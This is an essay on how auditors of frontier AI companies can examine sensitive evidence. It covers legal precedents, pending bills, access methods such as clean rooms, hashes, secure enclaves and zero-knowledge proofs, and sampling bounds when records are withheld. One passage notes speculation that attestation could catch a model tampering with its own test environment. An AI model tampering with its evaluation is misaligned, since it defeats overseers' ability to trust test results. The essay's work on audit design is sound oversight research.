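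A bank may show the material to its own directors, officers and employees when its business requires it. An outside auditor can see it after agreeing in writing to use it only for the engagement. Before the Federal Reserve revised the rules in 2020, outside auditors had to read the material on the bank's premises and could not keep copies. AI companies could adopt much of this, because it limits both employees and outsiders to what they need to know.

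The precedent helps less with disputes. The secret belongs to the regulator, so the bank can't rewrite the rules to keep out an unwelcome auditor. An AI company under audit owns its secrets and writes the rules for sharing them.

US inspectors general have faced something much closer to this conflict. They audit and investigate federal agencies from the inside, and report to the head of the agency and to Congress. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave them access to all records available to the agency that relate to its programmes and operations. In 2010, FBI lawyers began to argue that this access did not always cover grand jury material, wiretap records and consumer credit information, because other laws restricted who could see them.

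The leaders of the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, dealt with the problem by giving the department's inspector general permission to see the records. He could usually get them, but only after delays and with the approval of officials he was supposed to oversee. In July 2015, the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the other laws did restrict his access in some circumstances. Congress then passed the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016, which gives inspectors general timely access despite any other law, unless that law expressly mentions inspectors general and limits their access.

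A charter that promises internal auditors "unrestricted access" could fail in the same way. The company's security policy might allow only named engineers to read a certain log, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that this specific rule overrides the charter's general promise. The charter should therefore state that it takes priority over internal confidentiality rules unless the board has approved an exception that names internal audit. The charter can't override the law, so legal restrictions, such as those on classified information, would still apply.

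The Justice Department's rules also allow refusals. The attorney general, who heads the department, may stop the inspector general from doing an audit that requires certain very sensitive information, such as details of undercover operations or threats to national security. The attorney general must take responsibility for the refusal by giving the reasons in writing, and within 30 days the inspector general must send them to the committees of Congress that oversee the department.

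An inspector general has legal rights and can appeal to Congress, whereas an internal auditor depends on a charter that the board can change. Even with those advantages, inspectors general waited six years for a solution. A frontier AI company might release several generations of models in that time, so its procedure for handling refusals needs deadlines of days or weeks.

### What laws, codes and accords provide

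Recent legal texts are mostly about outside auditors, but Commitment 8 of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers a company's assessment of its own risk processes. The results go to the board or an equivalent body. The code gives a chief audit executive and a head of internal audit as examples of who might be responsible. It also expects signatories to give the people who manage systemic risk adequate resources, including access to information, but it doesn't specify which records an internal auditor may read or who settles a dispute.

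The code combines "appropriate" access for outside model evaluators, a term it defines loosely, with security measures that suit the risk. It was finalized in July 2025 and applies only to companies that sign it.

The most detailed U.S. proposal on auditors' access is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would set up two kinds of outside review. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years would have to hire a third party each year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending would also need a government-licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards were adequate and to report at least every six months.

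The bill would give both reviewers a right to timely access to the records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for their work, but it would let the developer restrict them differently. The developer could require the annual compliance auditor to work on its premises, and forbid her to take notes or keep copies, to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. Its security rules for the licensed verifier would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

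The narrower wording makes it harder for a company to use security as an excuse, but it probably leaves a gap. Model weights are presumably a trade secret, but a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a toxin may not be, even though it could do more harm than most trade secrets. Adding public safety and cybersecurity to the verifier's section would close the gap, and the requirement to tailor the rules narrowly could stay.

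The bill also requires the licensed verifier to keep the unredacted report and its supporting materials for at least five years. If "supporting materials" includes the underlying evidence, a verifier with several clients would build up an archive that is an attractive target for theft. Congress could let the verifier meet this duty by sealing the evidence on the developer's premises, with a way to detect tampering.

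The verifier must describe any material limit on its access in its report. The bill has no equally explicit rule for the annual audit, whose report must describe what kind of information the auditor reviewed but need not describe what the company withheld. If a developer unlawfully refused access, the US attorney general could seek a court order and a penalty of up to $1 million a day. That is a strong threat, but a court case is slow compared with a six-month reporting cycle. The bill provides a faster process for disputes about redactions in a verifier's published report. A Commerce Department official would decide within 30 days whether a redaction was justified, and could read the full report in private. A similar process for disputes about access would help.

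The bill would not give internal auditors their own right of access, so an outside auditor could have a stronger legal claim to a record than the company's own chief audit executive. A company could partly correct this through the safety framework that the bill would require it to publish and comply with, which must cover internal governance. If the framework promised internal auditors access to certain records, refusing them would plausibly break the law as well as the charter.

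The bill is a long way from becoming law. It went to two House committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). OpenAI has endorsed the bill's requirement for independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By 1 December, his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to start again. Democrats will control the House from January, and Keith (*Energy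 and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026) expects Frank Pallone to chair the main committee responsible for the bill.

The outcome also matters for state laws. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the legislation would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (SB 315). Under the rewritten version that Lau and colleagues describe, federal law would override only state AI laws that are less strict. A state could then keep stronger rules on audits.

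As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers' safety measures, and a second California bill, AB 1405, would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Such schemes could help a company decide whom to trust with its secrets, but a designated or registered auditor would still need a right to see the evidence. The bills' legislative session ended in November 2026, so either bill would need to be reintroduced if it had not passed by then.

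In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR. A company could keep that promise while showing its auditor very little, so their contract will have to settle what the auditor may read, how the auditor must protect it, and who decides when they disagree.

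## Ways to give access without handing over the secret

A security team that refuses to email an auditor the forensic record of a break-in may still let her read it in a locked room. Many disputes over access are about the method, so a company that can only send the file or refuse will refuse more often than it needs to. Companies have at least six methods to choose from, listed here from most to least exposing: the auditor can take a copy, read the material in a clean room, use a system within limits on time and queries, watch staff run a test she has designed, have a protected chip run the test, or check a mathematical proof of the result.

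### Handing over a copy

An auditor with her own copy of a file can search it freely and follow up anything odd without the people being audited seeing which lines interest her. But she has to trust that the copy is genuine and complete, because an edited log looks much like an unedited one.

The weakness is that copies multiply. A laptop makes an automatic backup or a colleague forwards an email, and the company can't recall either file. Marking each recipient's copy slightly differently helps the company find out who leaked a document but doesn't stop the leak. That risk is acceptable for organisation charts and most policies, but not for model weights or working attacks.

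An internal auditor rarely needs a copy of a frontier model, and few people get one. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026), a paper by staff of Google and several evaluation bodies, observes that only evaluators with close ties to a developer, such as its own employees, tend to get a copy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that a company may want to let only some of its own staff access its weights.

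### Reading in a clean room

Gomez and colleagues list controls that stop an auditor from taking records out of a clean room. The auditor works on a virtual desktop, a computer that runs on the company's servers and is displayed on her screen. The company separates that desktop from other networks and lets it reach only approved model interfaces. The company also disables the clipboard, external drives and screen capture. It logs everything she does, apart from passwords and other credentials, and records who opened or changed each piece of evidence.

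For the most sensitive items, the auditor has to go to a secure room at the company's headquarters, like those where US officials read classified documents. Gomez and colleagues' examples are the encryption keys for the weights and the details of new vulnerabilities. But an auditor will rarely need to see a key, since she can check who is able to use it without reading it.

A clean room suits claims that somebody has to judge by reading, such as whether the evaluators tried hard enough or whether an incident deserved its "minor" rating. It controls only what leaves the room, so the auditor has to trust that the records the company brought in are real and complete. She can reduce this problem by choosing items from an index herself and watching an engineer export them from the original system.

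The controls can be too weak to protect the secret or too strict for the auditor to do her work. Even with screen capture disabled, she can photograph the screen with a phone, which is one reason to require a visit for the most sensitive secrets, and nothing stops her from remembering what she read. But if the desktop has only a document viewer and she has 4,000 log entries to match, she will probably check 40 by eye and give up on the rest. The company should install a spreadsheet, a search tool and a programming language. If she needs an AI model to summarise long transcripts, it should run inside the isolated network, because anything she pastes into an outside model leaves that network.

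### Working papers, activity logs and the end of access

The company needs a step for releasing an auditor's notes, because she can't report a finding if her notes can't leave the room, and the room offers little protection if she can take out whatever she types. She could keep her full working papers inside, with the log lines and extracts that support each finding, and ask to release a short version. A reviewer from outside the audited team reads the short version within, say, two working days, and may ask her to mask details such as a server name or a prompt. The reviewer should not be able to soften her conclusions. If they disagree about whether a sentence is secret or merely embarrassing, they can use the same appeal procedure as for a refused request.

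The full papers have to remain available for as long as anyone might question the finding. The audit committee may ask for the evidence, and next year's auditor will want to know exactly what was wrong before checking the fix. On the last day of the audit, the current auditor can record a hash of the sealed folder, so that anyone who reopens it can tell whether the contents have changed. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division for finished reports, with the full text going to the board and a redacted or summarised version to outsiders.

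Logs of the auditor's activity help catch misuse, but they also show what she suspects. If she searches for one engineer's name and then opens three tickets from a weekend in May, anyone reading the logs can see where the audit is heading. The audited team shouldn't read them, even if it is the security team and normally reads every log in the company. Software could raise an alarm when she opens 500 records in an hour, and someone outside that team could then read the details and tell the chief audit executive. Internal audit should get its own copy of the logs because they are good evidence of what it examined.

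Time-bound access is one of the principles behind the controls that Hurel and colleagues propose. The easiest way to apply it is to set an expiry date when granting access, so that an account closes unless somebody renews it. The auditor usually has other access to withdraw too, such as a badge for the secure room, a key for a model interface, membership of shared folders, or a forgotten test account. Somebody else should try each route afterwards to confirm that it no longer works.

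### Limits on time and queries

A company can let the auditor use a system directly but limit how long and how much she uses it. Gomez and colleagues suggest this for hidden reasoning traces and restricted test interfaces, and cite the limited access that OpenAI gave the evaluator Apollo Research. A limit makes it harder to extract material in bulk, such as enough of a model's answers to train an imitation. It doesn't protect a secret that fits into one answer, such as a synthesis route, and several auditors could get around it by pooling their allowances.

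The cap also limits what the auditor can conclude. After *n* independent queries without a failure, she can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. With a cap of 500 queries, that is 0.6%, so she cannot confirm a claim that the model fails less than once in 1,000 requests. She should do this calculation when the company proposes the cap. Her result will also hold only for requests like the ones she sent, not for the different ones a determined attacker will send.

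The auditor also has to trust that the interface is connected to the right model. The company's staff can normally read her queries, and if they train the next model on those queries, even by accident, that model would look safer in the next audit than it is.

### Tests that the auditor designs and watches

The auditor can also watch while company staff run the test. This works for data as well as models. EleutherAI, an AI research group, and OpenMined, a privacy software non-profit, tried something similar on the private training data of a language model. They wanted to know whether the model had learned from dangerous material about certain biological agents. According to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, they also wanted to know whether an outside evaluator could find this out without reading the data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems*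 (2025) describes how outside researchers studied the viewing data of the video platform Dailymotion in 2023 without seeing it.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined's software, PySyft, replaces some of the watching with a fixed procedure. The owner of the data publishes a mock version with the same format but invented contents. The evaluator writes her program using the mock version, and the owner reads and approves it. The program then runs on the real data, and the evaluator receives only the output that both sides agreed on.

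An internal auditor could use this method to test a claim that the training data contains no customer conversations, or that a little fine-tuning doesn't bring back a dangerous ability. She has to trust that staff used the real data and ran the program she wrote. To check the search, she can add ten of her own documents to a copy of the data and see whether the search finds them all. She should also watch from the moment the engineer logs in and note which folder each command specifies, because what appears on the screen could have been prepared in advance.

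An auditor could piece together sensitive information from many small outputs. Even if a program returns only a count, an auditor who runs it 1,000 times with ever narrower searches could work out what the text says. Whoever approves the programs should therefore review the whole series of runs.

### What matching hashes show

An auditor learns little from watching a test if customers use a different model from the one tested. She can check that the two are the same by comparing their hashes, short codes that change if anything in a file changes. With SHA-256, a common hash function, there is no known practical way to find two files with the same hash or to work back from the hash to the weights, so the company can show her the hash without exposing the model. Researchers have made different files with the same hash using the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so she should ask which function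 the company uses.

For example, a company might test a model on 3 March, train it further on 10 March and release it on 20 March. On the day of the test, the evaluation software records a hash that begins 7c1e. On 25 March, the auditor picks one of the servers that answer customers and watches an engineer hash the model file on it. The result begins a940, so she knows that the company released a different file from the one it tested. The hashes don't show how different the files are, because changing one number or training for a week would each produce a completely different hash. She needs the training records for 10 March to find that out.

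If all 64 characters had matched, the two files would be identical, bit for bit. Large models usually fill many files, so the company should hash each one and then hash the list, and the auditor should compare the final code. Even then, a match leaves several possibilities open:

- The product may use a different system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation and stores separately from the weights.
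- The filters that block dangerous requests are separate programs, and the company may have weakened them since the test.
- The company could fine-tune the model the next day, or keep the changes in a small add-on file and leave the main file as it was.
- The engineer may have hashed the tested file while the server runs another one.

The auditor can deal with most of this by having the engineer hash everything that shapes the product's answers, including the system prompt, filter settings, add-on files and software versions. She should repeat the check on dates the audited team doesn't know in advance. A false report of which file the server is running is harder to detect. She could send the same 100 prompts to the tested file and to the public product, with randomness switched off, and compare the answers. Different hardware can change a few words, so only large differences would be suspicious.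 For stronger evidence, she needs a machine whose owner can't falsify the report of what it is running.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, often called a secure enclave, is meant to provide that evidence. Whoever runs an ordinary computer can read everything in its memory, and can run one program while claiming to run another. Trask and colleagues explain how a modified chip makes both much harder. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that authenticate the matching public key. At the start of each protected session, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the session holds in memory, so anyone who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

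The signing key makes remote attestation possible, in which the chip gives a distant user evidence of what software it has loaded. In an audit, this could work as follows:

1. As the machine starts, the chip hashes each layer of software before that layer takes control.
2. The auditor sends a random number that she has never used before. The chip signs the hashes together with her number and a new public encryption key.
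3. She checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. Her number shows that nobody has sent her an old report. She then compares the hashes with those of the software she expects.
4. She encrypts her test questions with the new key, so that only the protected session can read them. The company sends the weights in the same way.
5. The test runs, the session returns only the agreed result, and the machine deletes the rest.

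The comparison in the third step provides little assurance unless somebody has read the software's source code and confirmed that building it produces the same hashes. Attestation shows only which program the chip loaded, so a bad program can have a valid attestation. If the software permits remote login, for example, an administrator could change it after the chip has signed its report.

The method suits claims that a program can test automatically, such as a benchmark score or the number of log entries without an approval. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a protocol in which the chip signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. Customers can later check that their answers come from the same model. The chip can also certify that a smaller model is a compressed version of a larger one, which would provide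 a legitimate explanation for a mismatch between their hashes. The method is a poor fit for open-ended investigations, because an auditor who receives only a score can't follow up a strange answer.

### Prototypes from 2024 to 2026

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues piloted the method in 2024 with the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built their version on Amazon's cloud. In a 2026 successor to the 2024 pilot, described in OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested a Google model with secret prompts.

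| Prototype | Model and test | Time or cost | Whom the parties had to trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues | GPT-2, with five rows of a biology dataset | 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to move the data and run the test | AMD and Nvidia for the chips, Nvidia and Microsoft for checking the attestation |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip | Amazon |
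| Trask and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (size undisclosed), on private prompts about harmful content | One Nvidia H100 chip, no running cost given | Intel, Nvidia and Google |

The 2024 pilot used a public model and public data, so it mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. Writing and approving the test took nearly all of the 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck in 2026.

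The costs are hard to extrapolate. In the Cambridge prototype, the protected processor produced 1.84 tokens a second, so 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours, compared with roughly 8 minutes on the graphics chip. Most of the difference came from using a general-purpose processor, and the protection about doubled the cost. The paper puts the total at 21.7 times the cost of the graphics chip, but the prices it lists give about 48 times, and the lower figure matches the unprotected processor. The compressed model also answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one, so tests of it only approximate tests of the original.

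Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version on protected graphics chips might cost as little as five times the normal amount. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5% extra computation. Neither figure was measured on a frontier model.

The 2026 pilot is more relevant because both sides had something real to protect. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical paper qualifies this claim. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it. The operating system's source code was open, but outsiders couldn't rebuild the exact version in use to confirm its hash. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement,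 and there is no sign that Google abused its position. Still, the evaluators' confidence that Google couldn't see their prompts rested partly on trusting Google.

Microsoft's cloud has had the same problem. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a private chat system whose demo required trust in Microsoft because it ran on closed Microsoft software.

An internal auditor would be in a similar position, since her employer may own the machines, write the software and run the attestation service. She could use the method to hide her questions from the evaluation team and to confirm that the team ran her program. To do this, she should check the chip's signature herself and get the expected hashes from somebody outside the team.

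She would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest-level code is closed. Schnabl and colleagues cite several research attacks on such chips and suggest running the same audit on different manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can rely on whichever they trust. Using several chips gives better evidence that the result is correct but weakens secrecy, because one broken chip is enough to leak the weights or the questions.

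Frontier models also need many chips working together, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about the model. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, finds it unclear whether the security assumptions behind TEEs are acceptable. That caution seems right when the weights are on someone else's machines. When they stay on the company's own secured machines, the alternative to a TEE is an ordinary computer, which protects them less.

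Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also stop a model that tampers with its own test environment, because the hashes would no longer match. That would require hashing the software repeatedly, but the chip in their design hashes it only as it loads.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. It lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball, identical apart from their colour, and wants to convince her colour-blind friend Ben that they differ. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is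 convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

In a model audit, the company first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash with a random number mixed in. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) write in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that the commitment must reveal nothing about the weights and must prevent the company from later claiming that it stood for different ones. The random number matters most for short items such as a system prompt, because without it anyone could guess likely wordings and hash each one until one matched.

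The company then runs the model on the test questions and writes out the calculation as a long list of additions and multiplications. It encodes the list so that an error anywhere would almost certainly show up in a few random checks, much as Ben's swaps would expose a false claim. If the checks succeed, the auditor can be practically certain, without seeing any of the weights, that the committed model gave those answers.

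*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) applies this idea to benchmark scores. The proof shows that the company has weights that achieve the score, but it also reveals the general type of model. The auditor needs to check the weights' hash separately to know that customers get the same model.

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists several methods for proving how a model was trained, including zkDL for training and VeriLoRA for fine-tuning. Such a proof could establish that a particular procedure and set of files produced the model. The auditor would still have to check what is in the files, because a folder labelled "licensed books" might also contain customer conversations.

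The main obstacle is speed. Schnabl and colleagues describe proofs of a model's outputs as orders of magnitude slower than their own method. If that means a factor of 1,000, a ten-minute test would take about a week. None of these projects appears to have produced a proof for an evaluation of a frontier model.

A proof can also be valid even if the test is poor. Luck and colleagues show that a model can pass a certified test on questions its developer knew in advance and still do badly on new ones. The company should therefore commit to the model before the auditor reveals her questions. In the usual design, the company then sees the questions, so the auditor needs new ones for the next audit.

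### Choosing a method

The auditor should use the method that exposes the least information but could still show that the claim is false. To check a method, she can ask what she would see if the claim were false. If she would see the same thing as if it were true, the method can't test the claim, and she needs one that exposes more.

| Claim | A method that could miss a false claim | A method that would probably catch it |
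| --- | --- | --- |
| The released product is the one the company tested | Hashes of the weights, sent by email | Watching an engineer hash the weights, system prompt and filters on a randomly chosen server |
| The model does badly on a hacking test | A proof that uses questions the developer already knew | A rerun with new questions, which the auditor watches or a trusted execution environment protects |
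| The training data contains no customer conversations | Reading the data policy | A search that the auditor designs and checks with documents of her own |
| The model helps with fewer than 1 in 1,000 weapons requests | 500 queries | About 3,000 queries, within a time limit |
| The security team rated a blocked theft correctly | A summary by the security team | Reading the forensic record in a clean room |

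The rule should be weighed against the time and effort each method takes. A trusted execution environment exposes less than a rerun that the auditor watches, but it takes longer to set up, so an auditor with one small test and a release date next week may reasonably choose the rerun. She can also start with a less exposing method and ask for more access only if the result is suspicious. If a masked register shows four late escalations, she can read those four incidents in a clean room without reading the other 60.

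A company might also offer an impressive method that can't detect the failure in question. For example, a zero-knowledge proof of a test score can't show whether staff ignored an alarm. The auditor should therefore get the company to agree beforehand which result would count against the claim. If none of the methods the company will accept could produce such a result, she has to say so in her conclusion.

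## What an auditor can conclude when information is withheld

An auditor who has seen only part of the evidence can usually still conclude something, but how much depends on what the company withheld and how. Suppose she is testing the rule that two people must approve every copy of the model weights. The company logged 10,000 copies last year, and she counts any copy without two valid approvals as a failure.

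### Five restrictions and the errors they invite

The records a company withholds may or may not resemble the ones the auditor has read. Staff on a secret project could be just as careful as everybody else, but a team that wanted to hide its failures would also withhold the records of them. A "secret" label added before the auditor asked for a file is less suspicious than one added afterward.

When records are redacted, an auditor may count a failure as a success even though she reads every record. If the company blacks out the approvers' names instead of replacing them with codes, she can't see that the same person approved a copy twice, and her results won't show the mistake.

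An auditor who works from the audited team's summaries relies on that team's judgement, including its mistakes. A summary might list 40 copies as having "incomplete paperwork", which could mean a missing date or a missing approval. Even honest people tend to leave out exceptions they consider harmless.

An auditor should not generalise from a sample that the company's team chose. If the team gives her 299 of its 10,000 records and all of them are clean, she knows only that those 299 are clean, and the other 9,701 could all be failures. Even an honest team may pick its tidiest files because it thinks auditors want complete ones. She should select the records herself using random numbers and collect them the same day, before anyone can fix them.

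The company may also let an auditor see everything but forbid her to keep or report some findings. Her report may then mislead its readers even if her own conclusion is right, because a board that reads nothing about a fault will probably assume there isn't one. If she can't keep notes, she may also misremember what she found. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors attest that published summaries are fair. An internal auditor could apply the same test to her report to the board, and refuse to sign a conclusion that an omitted finding would contradict.

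### What a clean sample shows

Suppose for now that the company withholds nothing. If a share *p* of all the records are failures, a record that she draws at random is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* random records are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. She can reject any failure rate that would have made her clean sample very unlikely. By convention, that means a chance of 5% or less:

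(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Solving for *n* gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For a failure rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so she needs 299 clean records. For a failure rate of 5%, it is 58.4, so she needs 59.

Auditors call this 95% confidence, meaning that if 1% or more of the records were failures, she would get a clean sample at most 5% of the time. It's easy to misread this as a 95% chance that the true failure rate is below 1%. If she finds one failure among the 299, she can say only that the rate is below about 1.6%, with the same confidence.

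Redaction weakens what an auditor can conclude from apparently clean records. If she can recognise only a share *s* of the failures she reads, *n* apparently clean records show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* only when (1 − *sp*)^*n* ≤ 0.05. When redaction hides half of the failures, *s* is 0.5, and 299 apparently clean records show only that the failure rate is below 2%. To estimate *s*, she could have someone redact 20 known failures from an earlier audit in the same way and count how many a colleague recognises. Twenty is too few for a precise estimate, but if the colleague recognises only five, the redaction is clearly too heavy.

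The same arithmetic applies to summaries. If an auditor compares 59 randomly chosen summaries with the originals and all of them are accurate, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the summaries are misleading.

### When 500 of the 10,000 records are missing

Suppose that the company withholds 500 of its 10,000 records. The auditor draws 299 of the other 9,500 at random and finds no failures. She can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of those 9,500 records, or 95 at most, are failures. She knows nothing about the 500 withheld records, so she has to allow for all of them being failures. Her upper bound on the failure rate for the whole set is therefore (95 + 500) / 10,000, or 5.95%.

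Reading more of the open records barely helps. Even if the auditor read all 9,500 and found no failures, the bound would still be 5%, because all 500 withheld records could be failures. To get below that, someone on the audit team has to read some of the withheld records. If the company clears one auditor to read 59 of the 500, chosen at random, and that auditor finds no failures, the bound for the 500 drops to 5%, or 25 failures. The overall bound then falls to (95 + 25) / 10,000, or 1.2%.

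| What the audit team reads, finding no failures | Most failures among the 9,500 | Most failures among the 500 | Overall bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 299 open records | 95 | 500 | 5.95% |
| All 9,500 open records | 0 | 500 | 5% |
| 299 open records and 59 withheld ones | 95 | 25 | 1.2% |

The last figure comes with less confidence. Each of its two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%, and the joint confidence is at least 90%. To get back to 95%, the team could allow each bound a 2.5% chance of error, which takes 368 open records and 72 withheld ones. (The formula ignores the fact that nobody draws the same record twice. An exact calculation gives 93 and 23 failures instead of 95 and 25, which hardly matters.)

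One cleared auditor who reads 59 secret records therefore strengthens the conclusion more than a team that reads the remaining 9,201 open ones. A security team worried about exposure can offer a small sample to one person and still make the audit much more informative.

Treating all 500 withheld records as failures is usually too pessimistic, and an auditor who knows why the company withheld them may have good reasons to expect a much lower failure rate. But the sample doesn't support that expectation, so she should report it as her opinion, separately from the bound. If the company withholds a share *w* of the records and she has shown that the failure rate in the rest is below *p*, the overall bound is *w* + (1 − *w*)*p*. With *p* at 1%, the company can withhold about 100 of its 10,000 records before the bound passes 2%.

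Even a bound of 1% may be far too high for this control, because it would allow nearly 100 unapproved copies of the weights and a thief needs only one. A sample of 299 has about a 3% chance of including any particular one of the 9,500 open records, and no chance of including a record that the company withheld. If ten of the open copies lacked approval, the auditor would have only a 27% chance of finding any of them. Sampling is a good way to judge whether staff generally follow a rule but a poor way to find a single hidden incident. To look for one, she should have a program check the approvals for all 9,500 copies, and then read the riskiest records herself, such as those for copies made at night or sent to an unfamiliar server.

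### Completeness tests

These figures also depend on the company's log being complete. If staff made another 400 copies without logging them, she could conclude only that up to 995 of 10,400 copies, or 9.6%, lacked approval. She can't find those 400 by sampling more entries from the log.

The direction of the test matters. When an auditor starts from a list and looks for the evidence behind each entry, she learns whether the entries are true. To learn whether any are missing, she has to start somewhere else and work back to the list. For an incident register, she could start from:

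- alerts from the monitoring systems
- tickets in which staff asked the help desk for support
- the call records of on-call engineers
- emergency software changes and mass password resets
- complaints from customers
- invoices from outside forensic firms

A source can be used to check an incident register for omissions only if the people who keep the register couldn't edit that source. Invoices are useful because the finance department keeps them, and a security team that hid an incident may well have overlooked the related invoice.

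If the auditor traces 59 random alerts and can account for all of them, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the alerts are missing from the register. She needs a second source to check for incidents that set off no alert. If an alert is missing, the reason matters more than the rate, because a manager telling an engineer not to file a form is a much bigger problem than an engineer forgetting to file it.

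An auditor can use two sources to estimate roughly how many incidents both missed. Suppose the register lists 60 incidents, and a search of the help-desk tickets turns up 40, of which 30 are also in the register. The register contains 75% of the incidents found in the tickets. If it contains the same share of all incidents, the true total is 60 / 0.75, or 80. The two sources together account for 70, so about 10 incidents appear in neither. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that an incident missing from one source is no more likely to be missing from the other. But somebody who keeps an incident out of the register will probably avoid opening a ticket too, so the real number of missing incidents is likely to be higher than the estimate.

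An auditor can look for undisclosed training runs by accounting for computing power, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. If a company's chips could supply a million hours of computing in a month and the recorded runs used 930,000, she can ask what happened to the other 70,000. The chips may have been idle, and their power consumption might confirm this.

Completeness tests expose relatively little, because an auditor can match two lists using reference numbers and dates, without seeing the details of each incident. A company with good reason to withhold 500 records can therefore still let the auditor confirm that it is withholding only those 500.

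### How auditing standards treat missing evidence

Auditors of financial statements have detailed rules for what to do when information is withheld. Internal auditors don't give an opinion on accounts, so the rules don't bind them, but most of the reasoning applies to their work. The Institute of Internal Auditors' guide to planning internal audits (2026) also covers scope limitations and how to raise them with the board.

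The international rules are in IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*. If management restricts the audit so badly that the auditor would have to modify her opinion, she goes through these steps:

1. She asks management to remove the restriction.
2. If management refuses, she tells the board and looks for another way to get the evidence.
3. If she can't find one, she judges how much damage the undetected errors could do.
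4. If they could be material (large enough to matter) but not pervasive, she gives a qualified opinion, which means that the accounts are sound except for the possible effects of a particular matter.
5. If they could be both material and pervasive, she withdraws from the audit. If she can't withdraw, she gives no opinion at all, which accountants call a disclaimer.

Management's refusal of a request is not a scope limitation if the auditor can get enough evidence through another procedure. For example, an auditor who couldn't read a model's weights but watched an engineer calculate their hash has no reason to qualify her conclusion about whether two versions match.

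An effect is pervasive if it isn't confined to particular items, if it could involve a substantial proportion of the accounts, or if it concerns disclosures that are fundamental to understanding the accounts. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the latest Irish version of the standard, keeps this definition. At an AI company, withholding the logs of the system that checks everybody's identity would have a pervasive effect, because most other controls rely on that system. Withholding the 500 copy records normally wouldn't, if they all come from one project. But if that project is the company's most capable model, that 5% of the records may be what the board most needs to know about, so the auditor shouldn't decide by the number of records withheld.

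The US standard, PCAOB's *AS 3105*, is stricter about who caused the limitation. When the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily give no opinion, whereas a limitation caused by circumstances more often leads to a qualified opinion. This distinction is sensible because a client, unlike a fire, can choose which records the auditor doesn't see. The standard also allows a qualified opinion or a disclaimer when evidence about an uncertain matter existed but is no longer available because of management's retention policy. An AI company that deletes its flagged conversations after 90 days has therefore, in effect, restricted any later audit of them.

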